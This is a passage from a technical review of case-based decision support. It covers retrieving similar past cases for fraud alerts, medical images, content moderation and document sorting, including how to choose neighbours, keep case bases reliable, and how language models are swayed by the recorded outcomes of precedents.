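Weerts and colleagues designed a fraud-alert system for Rabobank that plots past cases around each alert. An alert is a transaction that the classifier has labelled as suspicious, and the analyst has to decide whether the label is right. Weerts and colleagues compared four distance functions for finding the past cases to plot. Their main innovation was to compare the SHAP values that explain the predictions, as well as the cases themselves.

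Weerts and colleagues first evaluated the system with a simulated analyst, whose confidence that an alert is fraudulent equals the plain or distance-weighted fraud share described earlier. Researchers can run this simulation on thousands of alerts with known outcomes and change only the distance function between runs. Weerts and colleagues ran it on several datasets and concluded that the display can be useful for processing alerts.

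The benefit will probably vary between datasets, because neighbours add little where their outcomes only reflect the classifier's uncertainty. They help most where the classifier keeps making the same mistake and the case base contains the corrected outcomes. A bank therefore needs to repeat the simulation on its own alerts before choosing a distance function.

The simulated analyst follows the formula exactly, so it gives every neighbour the intended weight, never stops after the first one, and ignores the classifier's confidence beside the plot. It also cannot notice a shared account number or telephone a customer. The simulation measures how much information the neighbours' outcomes contain. A real analyst with the full records might do better, by finding information in the five cases that the formula doesn't use, or worse, by just using them to confirm what the classifier recommended.

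Weerts and colleagues also showed the system to four fraud analysts at Rabobank, who found it useful and easy to use. That was a reasonable check of the design, but four people's opinions are weak evidence of accuracy. Users may well like a display that makes them feel more certain even if it doesn't improve their decisions.

A companion study, *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019), gives a reason for caution about showing people more information. Participants judged alerts with and without SHAP explanations. The explanations affected how they reached their decisions but made no significant difference to their performance, and the classifier's confidence score remained a leading source of evidence. Because the study only tested SHAP values as explanations for people to read, it does not rule out using them to search for neighbours.

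### Embeddings trained on human judgements

Even an accurate classifier may measure similarity in an unhelpful way. It is trained to separate the classes, and it can do this while ignoring most of what a person would notice within each class. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023) addressed this in *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support* by training an embedding on human judgements of similarity as well as on class labels.

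The judgements came from crowdworkers, who looked at a reference image and chose which of two other images was more similar to it. Each answer is called a triplet. For one triplet, the training penalty is:

penalty = max( *d*(reference, chosen) − *d*(reference, rejected) + 1, 0 )

If the chosen image is at a distance of 0.8 and the rejected one is at 1.2, the penalty is 0.6. The penalty is zero only when the rejected image's distance exceeds the chosen image's by at least 1. Liu and colleagues gave this penalty and the usual classification penalty equal weight. They collected 4,000 triplets for pictures of butterflies and moths and 2,000 for chest X-rays with and without pneumonia.

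They then tested whether the retrieved cases helped laypeople classify new images. The cases-only display showed one labelled example from each class, with no recommendation. The examples were either a random pair or the nearest to the image in each class, as measured by the new embedding or an ordinary classifier's embedding.

| Source of the examples | Butterfly or moth: people's accuracy | Pneumonia or normal: people's accuracy |
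|---|---|---|
| Embedding trained on labels and human judgements | 95.3% | 79.1% |
| Embedding trained on labels only | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Random examples from each class | 77.5% | 65.9% |

For butterflies and moths, the ordinary classifier's neighbours were worse than random examples, although classifiers of this kind were 97.5 per cent accurate. For the X-rays, the neighbours were no better than random examples. An embedding may therefore not retrieve helpful cases even if the classifier built on it is accurate.

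The reason for the improvement is less clear. When people compared the nearest examples each embedding found from the image's own class, they preferred the new embedding's example 53.2 per cent of the time for butterflies and moths and 51.6 per cent for X-rays, and the X-ray difference was not statistically significant. Such small preferences seem unlikely to explain gains of 35 and 15 percentage points. The examples from the other class may have mattered more, since a person choosing between two labelled pictures can more easily reject the wrong one if it looks less like the image.

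Liu and colleagues also used a simulation with fictional insects to test whether the human judgements mattered. The simulated person's accuracy was 72.3 per cent when the triplets were derived from the class labels alone, and 94.9 per cent when they were based on that person's own sense of similarity. This suggests that training on similarity judgements adds information that the labels don't contain.

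The same simulation shows how a display can lead someone to an answer without giving them any relevant evidence. Only head and body size determined an insect's class, but in one condition the simulated person looked only at tail length and texture. When shown the nearest example from each class, this person was right 75.9 per cent of the time. Accuracy rose to 100 per cent when Liu and colleagues instead paired the nearest example from the predicted class with the farthest example from the other class. The person chose the example that looked more similar, and the system had arranged for that example to have the predicted label. The classifier was right about every insect, but if it had been wrong, the same arrangement would have led the person to the wrong answer.

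Liu and colleagues call this selection rule persuasive and do not recommend it in practice. It also raised real people's accuracy, to 97.8 per cent for butterflies and moths and 90.0 per cent for X-rays. An experiment that measured only average accuracy would have favoured it, because the classifier was nearly always right. In the butterfly test, the classifier's accuracy of 97.5 per cent meant one error in 40 images. These experiments show that the choice of embedding can greatly affect people's decisions, but they include too few wrong predictions to show whether people would notice one.

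Later work has mostly tested embeddings against people's similarity judgements instead of their decisions. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) trained a model to imitate human judgements and used it to adjust several others. They tested the models by asking which of three images is the odd one out. For images from broadly different categories, the original models agreed with the majority of people 36 to 57 per cent of the time and the adjusted ones 66 to 69 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. Before the adjustment, one model placed lizards near plants and fruit with similar colours and textures.

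The improvement was smaller for subtle differences within a category, where the adjusted models scored 59 to 63 per cent and the best original model scored 63. A fallback often needs these finer comparisons, because the candidate past cases may all look broadly alike.

Expert judgements can help test embeddings. *Assessing Multimodal Chronic Wound Embeddings with Expert Triplet Agreement* (Kabus, Hindel and colleagues, 2026) used only 53 photographs from 21 patients with a rare genetic disease that makes the skin blister. A dermatologist compared wounds in 513 triplets, and the researchers used the answers to test embeddings rather than to train them. The best existing model agreed with the dermatologist 67.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. An embedding that combined adapted image features with written descriptions reached 73.5 per cent. Because only one dermatologist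 judged the wounds, it is hard to tell how much of the remaining disagreement comes from errors in the embedding. The researchers did not test whether the retrieved wounds improved treatment decisions.

When experts have no time to compare cases, their publications can show which cases they consider similar. Physicians who describe an unusual patient often cite earlier reports of similar patients. Shmueli, Bressem and Hope (2026), in *A dataset of clinically similar image pairs from citation-linked case reports*, followed these citations through 56,013 reports and extracted 86,144 pairs of similar images. Training an existing medical embedding on the pairs improved retrieval for every type of scan, body part and diagnosis tested.

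An embedding that retrieves better can still agree less with people's judgments. *QureRadEmbed* (2026) describes an embedding adapted to radiology reports and measures agreement by Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. On a benchmark that ranks reports by their clinically significant errors, the adaptation raised agreement from 0.207 to 0.336. On another, where people rated the similarity of sentences, agreement fell from 0.428 to 0.246.

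General-purpose embeddings have similar limits. Li, Groos and Bent (2026), in *Aligned Machine*, asked 115 people which of two pairs of words or pictures was more similar, and found that people's answers only partly agreed with those of 12 widely used models. A team that plans to use an existing embedding needs only its own reviewers and a few hundred of its own cases to run the same kind of test.

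### Which outcomes should the search include?

Once the system can measure the distance between cases, it can search the whole case base or restrict the search by outcome. The table shows the results of three selection rules for the bank's original transfer, which the classifier predicts is fraudulent. Transfer J, at a distance of 0.60, is the next closest fraudulent transfer after A and D.

| Selection rule | Cases shown | Recorded outcomes |
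|---|---|---|
| Three nearest overall | A, B, C | fraud, legitimate, legitimate |
| Three nearest within the predicted class | A, D, J | fraud, fraud, fraud |
| Nearest from each likely class | A, B | fraud, legitimate |

A search within the predicted class makes the strongest impression, but it would return only fraud cases for every transfer that the classifier labels as fraud, even when that label is wrong. *Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning* (2020) observes that a person will trust a prediction more if many neighbours belong to one class. That added trust makes sense only if the search could have returned neighbours from another class.

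Bayes' rule, which gives the effect of new evidence on a probability, makes the point exact. Let *S* stand for what the reviewer sees:

P(right given *S*) = P(*S* given right) × P(right) / [P(*S* given right) × P(right) + P(*S* given wrong) × P(wrong)]

Suppose 70 per cent of predictions are right. If the system searches only within the predicted class, a supportive display appears for every right prediction and every wrong one:

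(1 × 0.70) / (1 × 0.70 + 1 × 0.30) = 0.70

The reviewer should be exactly as confident as before.

Now suppose the system searches the whole case base, and the result is mixed: four neighbours agree with the prediction and one disagrees. If this happens for 60 per cent of right predictions and 30 per cent of wrong ones, the calculation becomes:

(0.60 × 0.70) / (0.60 × 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.30) = 0.42 / 0.51 ≈ 0.82

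The mixed display is better evidence than five supporting cases, although it looks less convincing. When the search produces anything other than the mixed display, the chance that the prediction is right falls to 0.28 / 0.49, or about 57 per cent. A display that can raise justified confidence in some cases must be able to lower it in others, because the average over all cases has to remain 70 per cent.

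A search within the predicted class can still be useful, even though the agreement between the outcomes and the prediction carries no information. A nearest fraud case at a distance of 0.10 supports a fraud prediction more than one at 2.00, provided the reviewer can see the distances and knows what distances are normal. The details of a case can also be informative, as the account number was for the analyst.

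A search of the whole case base can have nearly the same problem if the distance depends too heavily on the predicted label. Another of Hanawa and colleagues' tests requires the nearest case to belong to the class that the model predicted. They reason that users who see a dog offered as the reason for the label "cat" may stop trusting a model that is right. For a fallback, however, a case that contradicts the prediction is often the most useful one to retrieve. The best measure, based on gradients, passed the test for an average of 99.6 per cent of inputs. If a classifier that is right 90 per cent of the time used such a measure, at most 0.4 of every 100 inputs would have a nearest case that disagrees with the prediction, so at least 9.6 of the 10 wrong predictions would come with a supporting case. Seeing a supporting case would therefore raise the reviewer's justified confidence from 90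 per cent to at most 90.4.

Liu and colleagues warn that cases retrieved with a different embedding from the classifier's serve to persuade users rather than justify the prediction. This risk is serious if the system also searches only the predicted class, because it then selects the most convincing example for a prediction already made. If it searches every class, the separate embedding can retrieve cases that contradict the prediction, so the cases work more like a second opinion.

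Showing the nearest case from each likely class avoids favouring the prediction. Liu and colleagues call this neutral decision support when the screen omits the recommendation. *PCNN* (2023), a study of bird identification, similarly takes one neighbour from each of several top-ranked classes. When a fallback has a conformal trigger, the conformal set already lists the likely classes, so the system can retrieve one case for each.

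This rule again fixes the number of cases with each outcome in advance, so the reviewer has to compare how closely they resemble the new case, which makes the distance measure especially important. The rule also hides how common each outcome is among similar cases. A screen with one fraudulent and one legitimate transfer looks evenly balanced even if 19 of the 20 nearest transfers were legitimate. The system can correct this impression by stating that share next to the two cases. For an ambiguous input, showing the two cases with the share is probably the best default, because the reviewer sees the closest case for each outcome and how often each outcome occurred nearby.

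### Keeping the case base reliable

Even a good distance measure can retrieve a case whose recorded outcome is wrong. The most important thing to store with an outcome is its source. "Fraud" may mean that the account holder denied making the payment, that an analyst thought it looked suspicious, or that an earlier model blocked it and nobody complained. Weerts and colleagues suggest a separate colour for unverified cases, and a fuller record would name the source and date of each outcome. Wrong outcomes can also cause errors in a language model that reads the cases.

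Correct outcomes can become outdated. After a policy change, a moderation decision that followed the old rules may be a bad precedent. Staff can relabel the stored cases, as they do at Xiaohongshu, or the system can exclude cases from before the change. Fraud is different because the facts of an old theft do not change, although thieves may have abandoned the method. Deleting old transfers by age alone would remove the only examples of a method that later returns.

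Rare classes create a conflict between finding relevant cases and estimating probabilities. If fraud is rare, a random sample of past transfers may contain no useful frauds, so a bank may store a larger share of its frauds than of its legitimate transfers. The fraud share among a new transfer's neighbours then overstates the risk. Suppose half the stored transfers are fraudulent, compared with 20 per cent of those that reach the analyst. If 40 per cent of the neighbours are fraudulent, the uncorrected odds of fraud are 2 to 3. The bank should multiply these odds by 1/4, because the odds of fraud are 1 to 4 among transfers that reach the analyst but 1 to 1 among stored transfers. The corrected odds are 1 to 6, which is a probability of about 14 per cent. The bank can keep the extra frauds for retrieval, but it should correct the share before showing it.

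Duplicates make one piece of evidence look like several. If a customer made the same payment every month, five of those payments could fill all five places on the screen, and the analyst would see unanimous support from a single relationship between two accounts. Grouping the records by customer or event, and showing one from each group, leaves room for independent cases. Duplicates also distort testing, because the search will look better than it would on new cases if a test input has a near-copy in the case base.

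Retrieval also shows one person's record to someone handling another person's case. Removing the name may not be enough to hide who the person is. The disease that Kabus and colleagues studied affects at most about 20 people per million, and a clinician at a specialist unit might recognise one of the 21 patients from a photograph. A system can show only the fields that the comparison requires and limit who may open the full record, but a hidden field may be the one that reveals an error. In the bank's story, masking the account numbers would have concealed the link between the two transfers. The system could still report that the accounts match without displaying the number.

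When analysts' decisions are added to the case base, errors can reinforce themselves. For example, a bank might handle a group of similar transfers of which 30 per cent are always fraudulent. The classifier recommends releasing them all, and analysts see the recorded share of fraud among past cases before deciding. They catch half the frauds when the recorded share is 30 per cent, and proportionally fewer when it is lower. The bank records every missed fraud as legitimate, and each round of new records replaces the previous one.

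| Round | True fraud rate | Fraud share shown to analysts | Frauds caught | Share of new records marked "fraud" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| 2 | 30% | 15% | 25% | 7.5% |
| 3 | 30% | 7.5% | 12.5% | 3.75% |

After three rounds, the records make these transfers look nearly always safe, although nothing about the transfers has changed. The figures are invented, and in practice some customer complaints would correct the records. But the bank's statistics would not reveal the problem, because agreement between the analysts, the classifier and the past cases would rise in every round.

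A legitimate payment can also stay wrongly labeled as fraud. If the bank blocks it and the customer sends the money another way, the label may never be corrected, and the record may then count as evidence of fraud against the next similar payment.

To break the loop, the bank can require independent confirmation, such as a customer's statement, before a decision counts as a precedent. Many cases will remain unconfirmed, and the confirmed ones may not be typical, so the bank should also send a random sample of decisions, including released transfers, to an analyst who sees neither the recommendation nor the neighbours. This takes time, but it provides outcomes that the system did not influence. The case base has to store what the original reviewer saw before deciding, so that decisions made with the system's input can be kept apart from those made without it.

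### What to show when nothing is close

The system also needs a rule for deciding when a case is too far away to be relevant. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) gives two definitions of when a stored example applies to a new input. Under one, the example must be the nearest; under the other, its distance from the input must be below a fixed limit. The paper notes that a person cannot easily check that an example is the nearest without access to the whole collection. A limit is easier to check, and it lets the system report that no example applies.

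The designer can set the limit from the case base by measuring how far each past case is from its nearest neighbour. If 95 per cent of past transfers have a neighbour within a distance of 0.50, then 0.50 is a reasonable limit. The designer should remove duplicates first, since each has a neighbour almost no distance away and would make the limit too strict. In some applications, a separate limit for each stored case works better, as in the moderation system at Xiaohongshu.

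The unfamiliar transfer described earlier was 2.00 away from its nearest past case. For such an input, the screen should show that the bank has no similar past case and that the closest one is four times as far away as the limit. It should not display the five distant transfers in the usual layout, because their outcomes would look like ordinary evidence. Analysts can open them separately, with the distances marked. The screen should also show why the system referred the transfer.

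The limit should apply to each class separately. Suppose the system finds a fraudulent transfer at a distance of 0.10, but the nearest legitimate one is at 2.00. Showing both would reproduce Liu and colleagues' persuasive display, which pairs a close example of one class with a distant example of the other. The system should leave the space for the legitimate case empty, with a note that none lies within the limit and a count of the legitimate transfers in the case base. The lack of a close match is some evidence of fraud if there are 200,000 of them, but mainly a sign that the case base is too small if there are only 12.

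## Can retrieved cases decide an uncertain case without a person?

A system that finds close matches for an uncertain case can use them to decide the case without a person. It can count the matches' outcomes, combine those outcomes with the classifier's probabilities, or give the matches to a language model to decide. These methods save reviewers' time, but no reviewer is there to notice when the matches are misleading.

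### A vote among neighbours

The Xiaohongshu moderation system that Lu and colleagues describe decides posts by vote. Each stored post also has a written rationale for auditors, which doesn't affect the vote. Lu and colleagues set each post's similarity threshold by trying several values on a separate set of labelled posts. A lower threshold catches more violations but also flags more harmless posts, so they chose a value that balanced the two.

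Each stored post has its own threshold, so the nearest one doesn't always vote. The table shows an invented search with five results instead of the usual 16.

| Stored post | Similarity to the new post | Its threshold | Label | Does it vote? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.91 | 0.93 | high risk | no |
| Q | 0.88 | 0.85 | low risk | yes |
| R | 0.86 | 0.80 | safe | yes |
| S | 0.84 | 0.82 | low risk | yes |
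| T | 0.79 | 0.84 | safe | no |

"Low risk" wins by two votes to one, and the closest match doesn't count.

The system normally decides by retrieval and sends posts with no qualifying match to a moderator. Like the distance trigger described earlier, this trigger misses ambiguous inputs. For example, if ten stored posts qualify and their votes split four, three and three, the system automatically assigns the label with four votes, even though six votes went to other labels. It also refers a post to a moderator when labels tie on both votes and average similarity, but Lu and colleagues observed no such ties. A platform could also require a minimum margin and set it with the cost rule described earlier.

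Lu and colleagues built a benchmark of 50,000 public posts about antagonism between men and women, which 20 moderators sorted into four risk levels. They used 40,000 posts as the case base, 5,000 to set the thresholds and 5,000 for testing. They then simulated a policy change with four exemptions, including one for factual discussion of a single individual, which changed the labels of 10,000 posts. The table gives precision (the share of posts with a given label that deserve it) and recall (the share of posts deserving a label that receive it), both averaged over the four risk levels.

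| System | Original policy: precision / recall | After the change: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| Vote among stored posts | 84.6% / 83.9% | 82.9% / 82.8% |
| Fine-tuned language model with retrieved examples | 79.5% / 78.6% | 66.0% / 66.1% |
| Fine-tuned language model alone | 77.2% / 76.6% | 65.1% / 65.6% |

The results after the change show that relabelling stored posts is an effective way to update the system. They are weaker evidence for voting as a method, because a language model retrained on the revised labels would be a stronger competitor. Under the original policy, which allows a fairer comparison, the vote beat the best alternative by 1.5 to 11.8 percentage points, depending on the risk level and the measure. The developer built this benchmark from posts on its own platform, so it is not an independent test, but the vote also led on two outside datasets, one of unsafe prompts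 and one of Reddit comments.

Many of the remaining errors are in judging how serious a violation is. The system gave the right label to only 76.0 per cent of low-risk posts under the original policy. When Lu and colleagues merged the three violating levels into one, the system recognised 94.9 per cent of the violating posts in their validation set. If a platform removes high-risk posts but leaves low-risk ones online, confusing those two levels would still lead it to remove or keep the wrong posts.

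Lu and colleagues define coverage, how often the system decides without a person, but give no figure for it. Their accuracy measures count a referral as a miss, so the results don't distinguish a post sent to a moderator from one the system mislabelled.

In these tests, the vote's performance depended on the balance of labels and the number of near-duplicates in the case base, as well as its size. Average F1, a score that is high only when precision and recall are both high, rose from 64.0 per cent with 1,000 stored posts to 83.8 with 40,000. When the case base still held 40,000 posts but the most common label was eight times as frequent as the rarest, F1 fell to 69.3 per cent, and recall for the label with the worst results fell from 76.6 to 51.4 per cent. When three-quarters of the stored posts belonged to groups of near-copies, F1 was 69.5 per cent.

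### A blend of two sets of probabilities

A vote ignores the classifier, while a blend keeps its opinion and adjusts it. Tang and Zhao use this approach for skin images. Their system measures how similar a new image is to several prototypes of each disease and turns the similarities into a second set of probabilities. The prototypes can change the output only if all of these conditions hold:

- the classifier's top probability is below a threshold θ;
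- the prototypes' top probability is above a threshold β;
- the prototypes favour their first choice clearly over their second;
- the two sets of probabilities differ by more than a set amount;
- their top choices are different diseases.

The system then combines the two:

blended probability = α × classifier's probability + (1 − α) × prototypes' probability

Tang and Zhao report an α of 0.9, so the classifier's score gets a weight of 0.9 and the prototypes' score gets 0.1. In one of their examples, the classifier gave 0.48 to a benign keratosis and 0.47 to the correct diagnosis, a basal cell carcinoma. If the prototypes gave the carcinoma 0.90 and the keratosis 0.05, the blended score would be 0.9 × 0.47 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.51 for the carcinoma and 0.9 × 0.48 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.44 for the keratosis. The diagnosis would change from keratosis to carcinoma.

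If the classifier had given the keratosis 0.60 and the carcinoma 0.30, the blended scores would be 0.55 and 0.36, and the diagnosis would still be wrong. With α at 0.9, the prototypes can change the classifier's diagnosis only if its lead is less than a ninth of their lead for a different diagnosis. Because their lead can be at most 1, they can never overturn a classifier lead of more than about 0.11.

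This doesn't fit Tang and Zhao's description of the blend as favouring retrieval. In another of their examples, the probability of melanoma rises from 0.4 to 0.9, but with an α of 0.9 it could not exceed 0.46. The example would work if the prototypes had the weight of 0.9, so the weights may be reversed in the paper. Anyone reproducing the system would first have to determine which weighting is correct, because the two versions would classify many uncertain images differently.

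Across five classifiers and two image collections, accuracy was 0.3 to 2.2 percentage points higher with the full method than with the plain classifier. The full method also changes how the classifier is trained, by pulling images of the same disease closer together in the embedding. Tang and Zhao separated these effects for one classifier:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain classifier | 88.7% |
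| Plain classifier with prototypes and the conditions above | 88.8% |
| New training, no prototypes | 89.5% |
| New training, prototypes blended in for every image | 89.7% |
| New training, prototypes and the conditions above | 90.2% |

(The last two versions take their prototypes from a smoothed copy of the model.)

Adding retrieval to the plain classifier raised its score by 0.1 percentage points. The new training raised it by 0.8 points without retrieval, and adding retrieval then raised it by another 0.7. Similarity search seems to need an embedding trained for it, but even the 0.7-point gain from retrieval is uncertain, because the same plain classifier scored 0.9 points higher in the main comparison (89.6 per cent) than in this one.

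A small overall gain is what one would expect from a step that affects few images:

change in accuracy = share of images blended × (accuracy of the blend on them − accuracy of the classifier on them)

If the system blends 5 per cent of images and raises accuracy on them from 45 to 60 per cent, overall accuracy rises by only 0.75 percentage points. Choosing the thresholds therefore means trading accuracy on the blended images against the number blended. Tang and Zhao report that as θ and β rose, the blended decisions became more accurate, while overall accuracy first rose and then fell. They explain that stricter conditions let fewer images through. This explanation fits β but not θ, because raising θ loosens the conditions by counting more predictions as uncertain.

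The method also has no route to a person. If the classifier is unsure and the prototypes are too, the classifier's doubtful answer stands.

### A cascade that ends with a person

A system can use several automatic stages and send a person only the cases those stages cannot settle. *HIRA* (Tian, Chen and Queiroz, 2026) describes such a cascade for sorting a bank's trade-finance documents into 80 categories, many of them nearly synonymous. Retrieval is the first stage rather than a fallback from a classifier.

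Three searches compare the new document with stored ones, one by keywords, one by text embedding and one by page appearance. Each search ranks the stored documents, and a stored document's score is the weighted sum of 1/(10 + rank) over the searches. The system adds up the scores in each category, and if one category has at least 67.5 per cent of the total, it assigns that category to the new document.

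Otherwise, a language model receives the document's text, the closest stored documents and descriptions of the categories. If the system often confuses two categories, the model also receives words that have distinguished them before. The system accepts the model's answer only if its reported confidence is high and at least one retrieved document belongs to the chosen category. All other documents go to a reviewer, whose corrections are added to the case base.

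By the end of a stream of 30,233 documents, retrieval alone was deciding 61.6 per cent of documents and the language model another 32.2 per cent. Reviewers received the remaining 6.2 per cent, down from about 18.8 per cent at the start. They corrected 1,945 documents in all, which took one reviewer about six working days.

| System | Accuracy | Average F1 over the categories |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval alone, before any corrections | 66.3% | 50.2% |
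| Language model alone, without stored documents | 82.4% | 62.2% |
| Cascade before any corrections | 88.0% | 79.2% |
| Cascade after 1,945 corrections | 92.7% | 85.5% |

Tian and colleagues report an improvement in F1 from 62.2 to 85.5 per cent, but 62.2 is the score of the language model alone. The cascade scored 79.2 before reviewers made corrections, so the corrections account for 6.3 of the 23.3 points. The other 17 points came from combining retrieval with the language model, each of which did much worse alone. This is good evidence that a language model can benefit from retrieved cases, although outsiders can't repeat the test because the data are private.

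The cascade still makes mistakes that no reviewer will see. On the test documents, 7.3 per cent of its answers were wrong. If it refers 6.2 per cent of documents, at least 1.1 per cent must be wrong and unreviewed, even if every referred document is an error, which is unlikely. Tian and colleagues do not break the errors down by stage, so a bank could not tell from these results whether to tighten the threshold for retrieval or the one for the language model.

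A test on a public collection of 2,737 documents suggests that the last threshold, the language model's, affects the amount of human work more than the retrieval threshold does. Raising the language model's threshold from 0.90 to 0.95 increased corrections from 265 to 518 and F1 from 90.7 to 94.2 per cent. Raising the retrieval threshold to 0.85 instead sent more documents to the language model but produced only 298 corrections and no gain in F1. Small models that could see the threshold tended to report a confidence of exactly 0.95, so Tian and colleagues replaced the numerical score with ordered levels.

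The way the cascade stores corrections has a weakness. A correction gets more weight in later searches if retrieval had ranked its category low. Let *m* be the correct category's share of the total score minus the share of the strongest other category:

weight = exp(−*m* / 0.1), kept between 0.1 and 10

If retrieval gave the correct category 0.30 and another 0.50, *m* is −0.20 and the weight is 7.4. If the shares were reversed, the weight would be 0.14. Difficult documents therefore get more weight. But if the reviewer chooses the wrong category, the formula counts retrieval's right answer as a mistake and gives the mislabelled document a high weight, so the most damaging errors in the case base could have the most influence. A second reviewer could check corrections that have a high weight before they take effect.

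### When a language model reads past decisions

A past case contains facts and a recorded outcome, and these can influence a language model differently. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the two separately on refund and claim decisions in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*. They gave a model a written policy, a request and three past cases, and told it to decide by the policy.

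Yao and colleagues paraphrased nine public policies, including those of Airbnb, Apple and the US tax authority, and wrote 310 requests that were meant to be close calls. The model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash decided each request four times without past cases, and they kept the 65 that it both approved and denied at least once. The experiment is therefore especially relevant to fallbacks, which are meant to trigger when the model is unsure.

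For every request, they wrote six near-copies with a few details changed. Under the policy, three should be approved and three denied. They showed the model one set of three at a time, with all three outcomes given as "approve", all given as "deny", or no outcomes. The table gives the share of requests the model approved. Without past cases, it approved 55.1 per cent.

| Recorded outcomes shown | Past cases that deserved approval | Past cases that deserved denial |
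|---|---|---|
| All "approve" | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| None | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| All "deny" | 5.6% | 28.7% |

Switching the outcomes from "deny" to "approve" raised approval by 38.5 points in the first column and 44.9 in the second, or 41.7 on average (95 per cent interval 31.3 to 52.0). The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. With no outcomes shown, past cases that deserved approval led to 26.2 points fewer approvals than cases that deserved denial (interval 12.8 to 40.0). A second model, GPT-5.6 Luna, showed the same pattern, with a rise of 32.7 points from the outcomes and a fall of 21.0 points from the facts.

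The two effects partly cancel when the records are correct. The approval rate was 44.1 per cent with three rightly approved cases and 28.7 per cent with three rightly denied ones. It was 55.1 per cent with no cases, so retrieving even approved cases made a customer's request less likely to succeed.

In one request, a customer of the games store Steam wanted a refund for a game bought nine days earlier and played for three hours. An update had since removed the online mode that the store advertised. The paraphrased policy guarantees a refund within 14 days of purchase and under two hours of play, and leaves other requests to discretion. The three past cases made the same complaint, but all three should be denied. One asked for a refund of in-game currency, which the policy excludes. Another came from an account that had lost its right to a refund because of a ban, and the third was about a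 game bought 200 days earlier and played for 120 hours.

DeepSeek approved the request in one of six attempts without past cases, in none of six when the past cases read "deny", and in all six when they read "approve". In one of these six approvals, it justified the refund by saying that similar past cases had treated the removal of the online mode as valid grounds. An auditor would see a coherent argument that cites three records, and would have to check each record against the policy to learn that they were wrong.

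The reason the facts push in the opposite direction is uncertain. The model may be responding to what the request lacks, since three hours of play stands out next to three customers who played for under two. Or there may be a contrast effect, where strong cases make an average one look weak. The first might seem to be good reasoning, so Yao and colleagues had three people judge 40 of the requests from the policy alone. If the push corrected mistakes, it should have appeared mainly on requests that people would deny. It was 23.3 points on those and 24.6 on requests that people would approve. These estimates are rough, with only about 20 requests in each group, but they don't suggest that the push depends on the right answer.

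How closely the past cases resemble the request also matters. Yao and colleagues repeated the experiment and sometimes replaced a request's own near-copies with those of another request under the same policy:

| Past cases shown | Effect of switching outcomes to "approve" | Effect of facts that deserve approval |
|---|---|---|
| Near-copies of the request | +42.7 points | −29.0 points |
| Near-copies of another request | +9.0 points | −22.3 points |

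The effect of the outcomes shrank by about four-fifths, and its interval reached zero, while the facts kept most of their effect. A case base full of repeated claims will resemble the first row. A sparse one will resemble the second, so its recorded outcomes add little guidance, though the facts can still lower the approval rate. Yao and colleagues wrote all the past cases themselves, so nobody yet knows how closely cases from an ordinary search would match either row.

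The outcomes mattered less for requests that were easy for DeepSeek. When it was given another request's cases, switching their outcomes moved approval by 11.5 points on the 65 selected requests and by 4.0 points on 72 others. Near-copies can have a larger effect, even on requests that a model answers consistently without past cases. GPT-5.6 Luna gave the same answer all six times to 45 of the requests when it was given no past cases, but switching the outcomes on near-copies still moved its approval of those requests by 27.2 points.

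### Checking the recorded outcomes

One safeguard is to recheck the past cases before giving them to the model. Yao and colleagues built a case base from invented policies and reversed a quarter of its outcomes at random. They then had a language model decide every retrieved case again from its facts, and replaced the stored outcome with the new decision. They had decided beforehand to call the method a success if it removed at least 70 per cent of the shift that wrong outcomes caused.

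It missed this goal. Wrong outcomes shifted decisions by 15.7 points without the check and by 7.8 to 10.8 points with it, depending on the version. The reduction was therefore 31 to 50 per cent, but every version's interval included zero reduction. The check fell short partly because the checking model makes its own errors, which then appear on the screen as past decisions.

Yao and colleagues added a second analysis that measured only movement in the direction of the reversed outcomes. In that analysis, the check reduced a shift of 18.3 points to between −2.0 and 5.9. The method therefore seems to remove most of the original errors but introduce some new ones. The second analysis was not planned, so it deserves less weight than the missed goal.

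Simpler remedies gave mixed results. Taking the majority of four decisions left a shift of 17.6 points, because all four relied on the same wrong records. Hiding the outcomes and showing only the facts reduced the shift to 2.9 points when the errors were random. When the errors fell on the cases that the search ranked highest, the shift was 16.7 points with the outcomes hidden, compared with 40.2 with them shown and 4.9 to 9.8 with the check. Hiding the outcomes also doesn't reduce the shift caused by the facts.

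On 44 requests in this experiment whose answer followed directly from a rule, the model was right 89.4 per cent of the time without past cases and 94.7 per cent with them, even though a quarter of the stored outcomes were wrong. The difference is only seven decisions out of 132, but it suggests that examples can help a model apply a clear rule, although they can mislead it on a close call.

### Why precedents can still work better than written rules

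Chen and Zhang (2023) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Case Law Grounding*, which compared past decisions with written guidelines as a basis for judging online posts. Members of three Reddit communities decided whether to keep or remove comments, and two demographic groups rated how toxic posts were. Language models did the same tasks. Past decisions gave significantly more accurate results than guidelines in four of the five groups, by 16.0 to 23.3 percentage points for people and by 20.8 to 32.9 for language models.

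Their method gives the decision-maker a narrower task than Yao and colleagues' does. The system retrieves similar past cases, and a person or model marks each one as a precedent or as not applicable. In what Chen and Zhang call the binding version, the final decision then follows from the outcomes of the marked precedents. In the other version, the decision-maker sees the same cases but can decide freely. Only the binding version produced significant improvements. (In law, formal rules determine when a precedent binds, whereas here a case binds because the reader has marked it as applicable.)

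The two studies also use different standards for a right answer. In Chen and Zhang's experiment, a right answer matched the judgement of a particular group. A community's past decisions are direct evidence of that judgement, and a short list of guidelines leaves much of it out, so Chen and Zhang treat past decisions as reliable. In the refund experiment, a right answer followed the written policy, and Yao and colleagues deliberately showed wrong outcomes in some conditions. A model that follows past outcomes will therefore do well in the first experiment and badly in the second.

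A simple calculation shows how the same behaviour can help or harm. Suppose a model is right on 55 per cent of close calls without past cases, and that with them it always copies the outcome of the nearest one. Suppose also that the correct outcome of the nearest case is the right answer to the new case 80 per cent of the time. If a share *e* of the records is wrong, the model's accuracy is:

0.80 × (1 − *e*) + 0.20 × *e*

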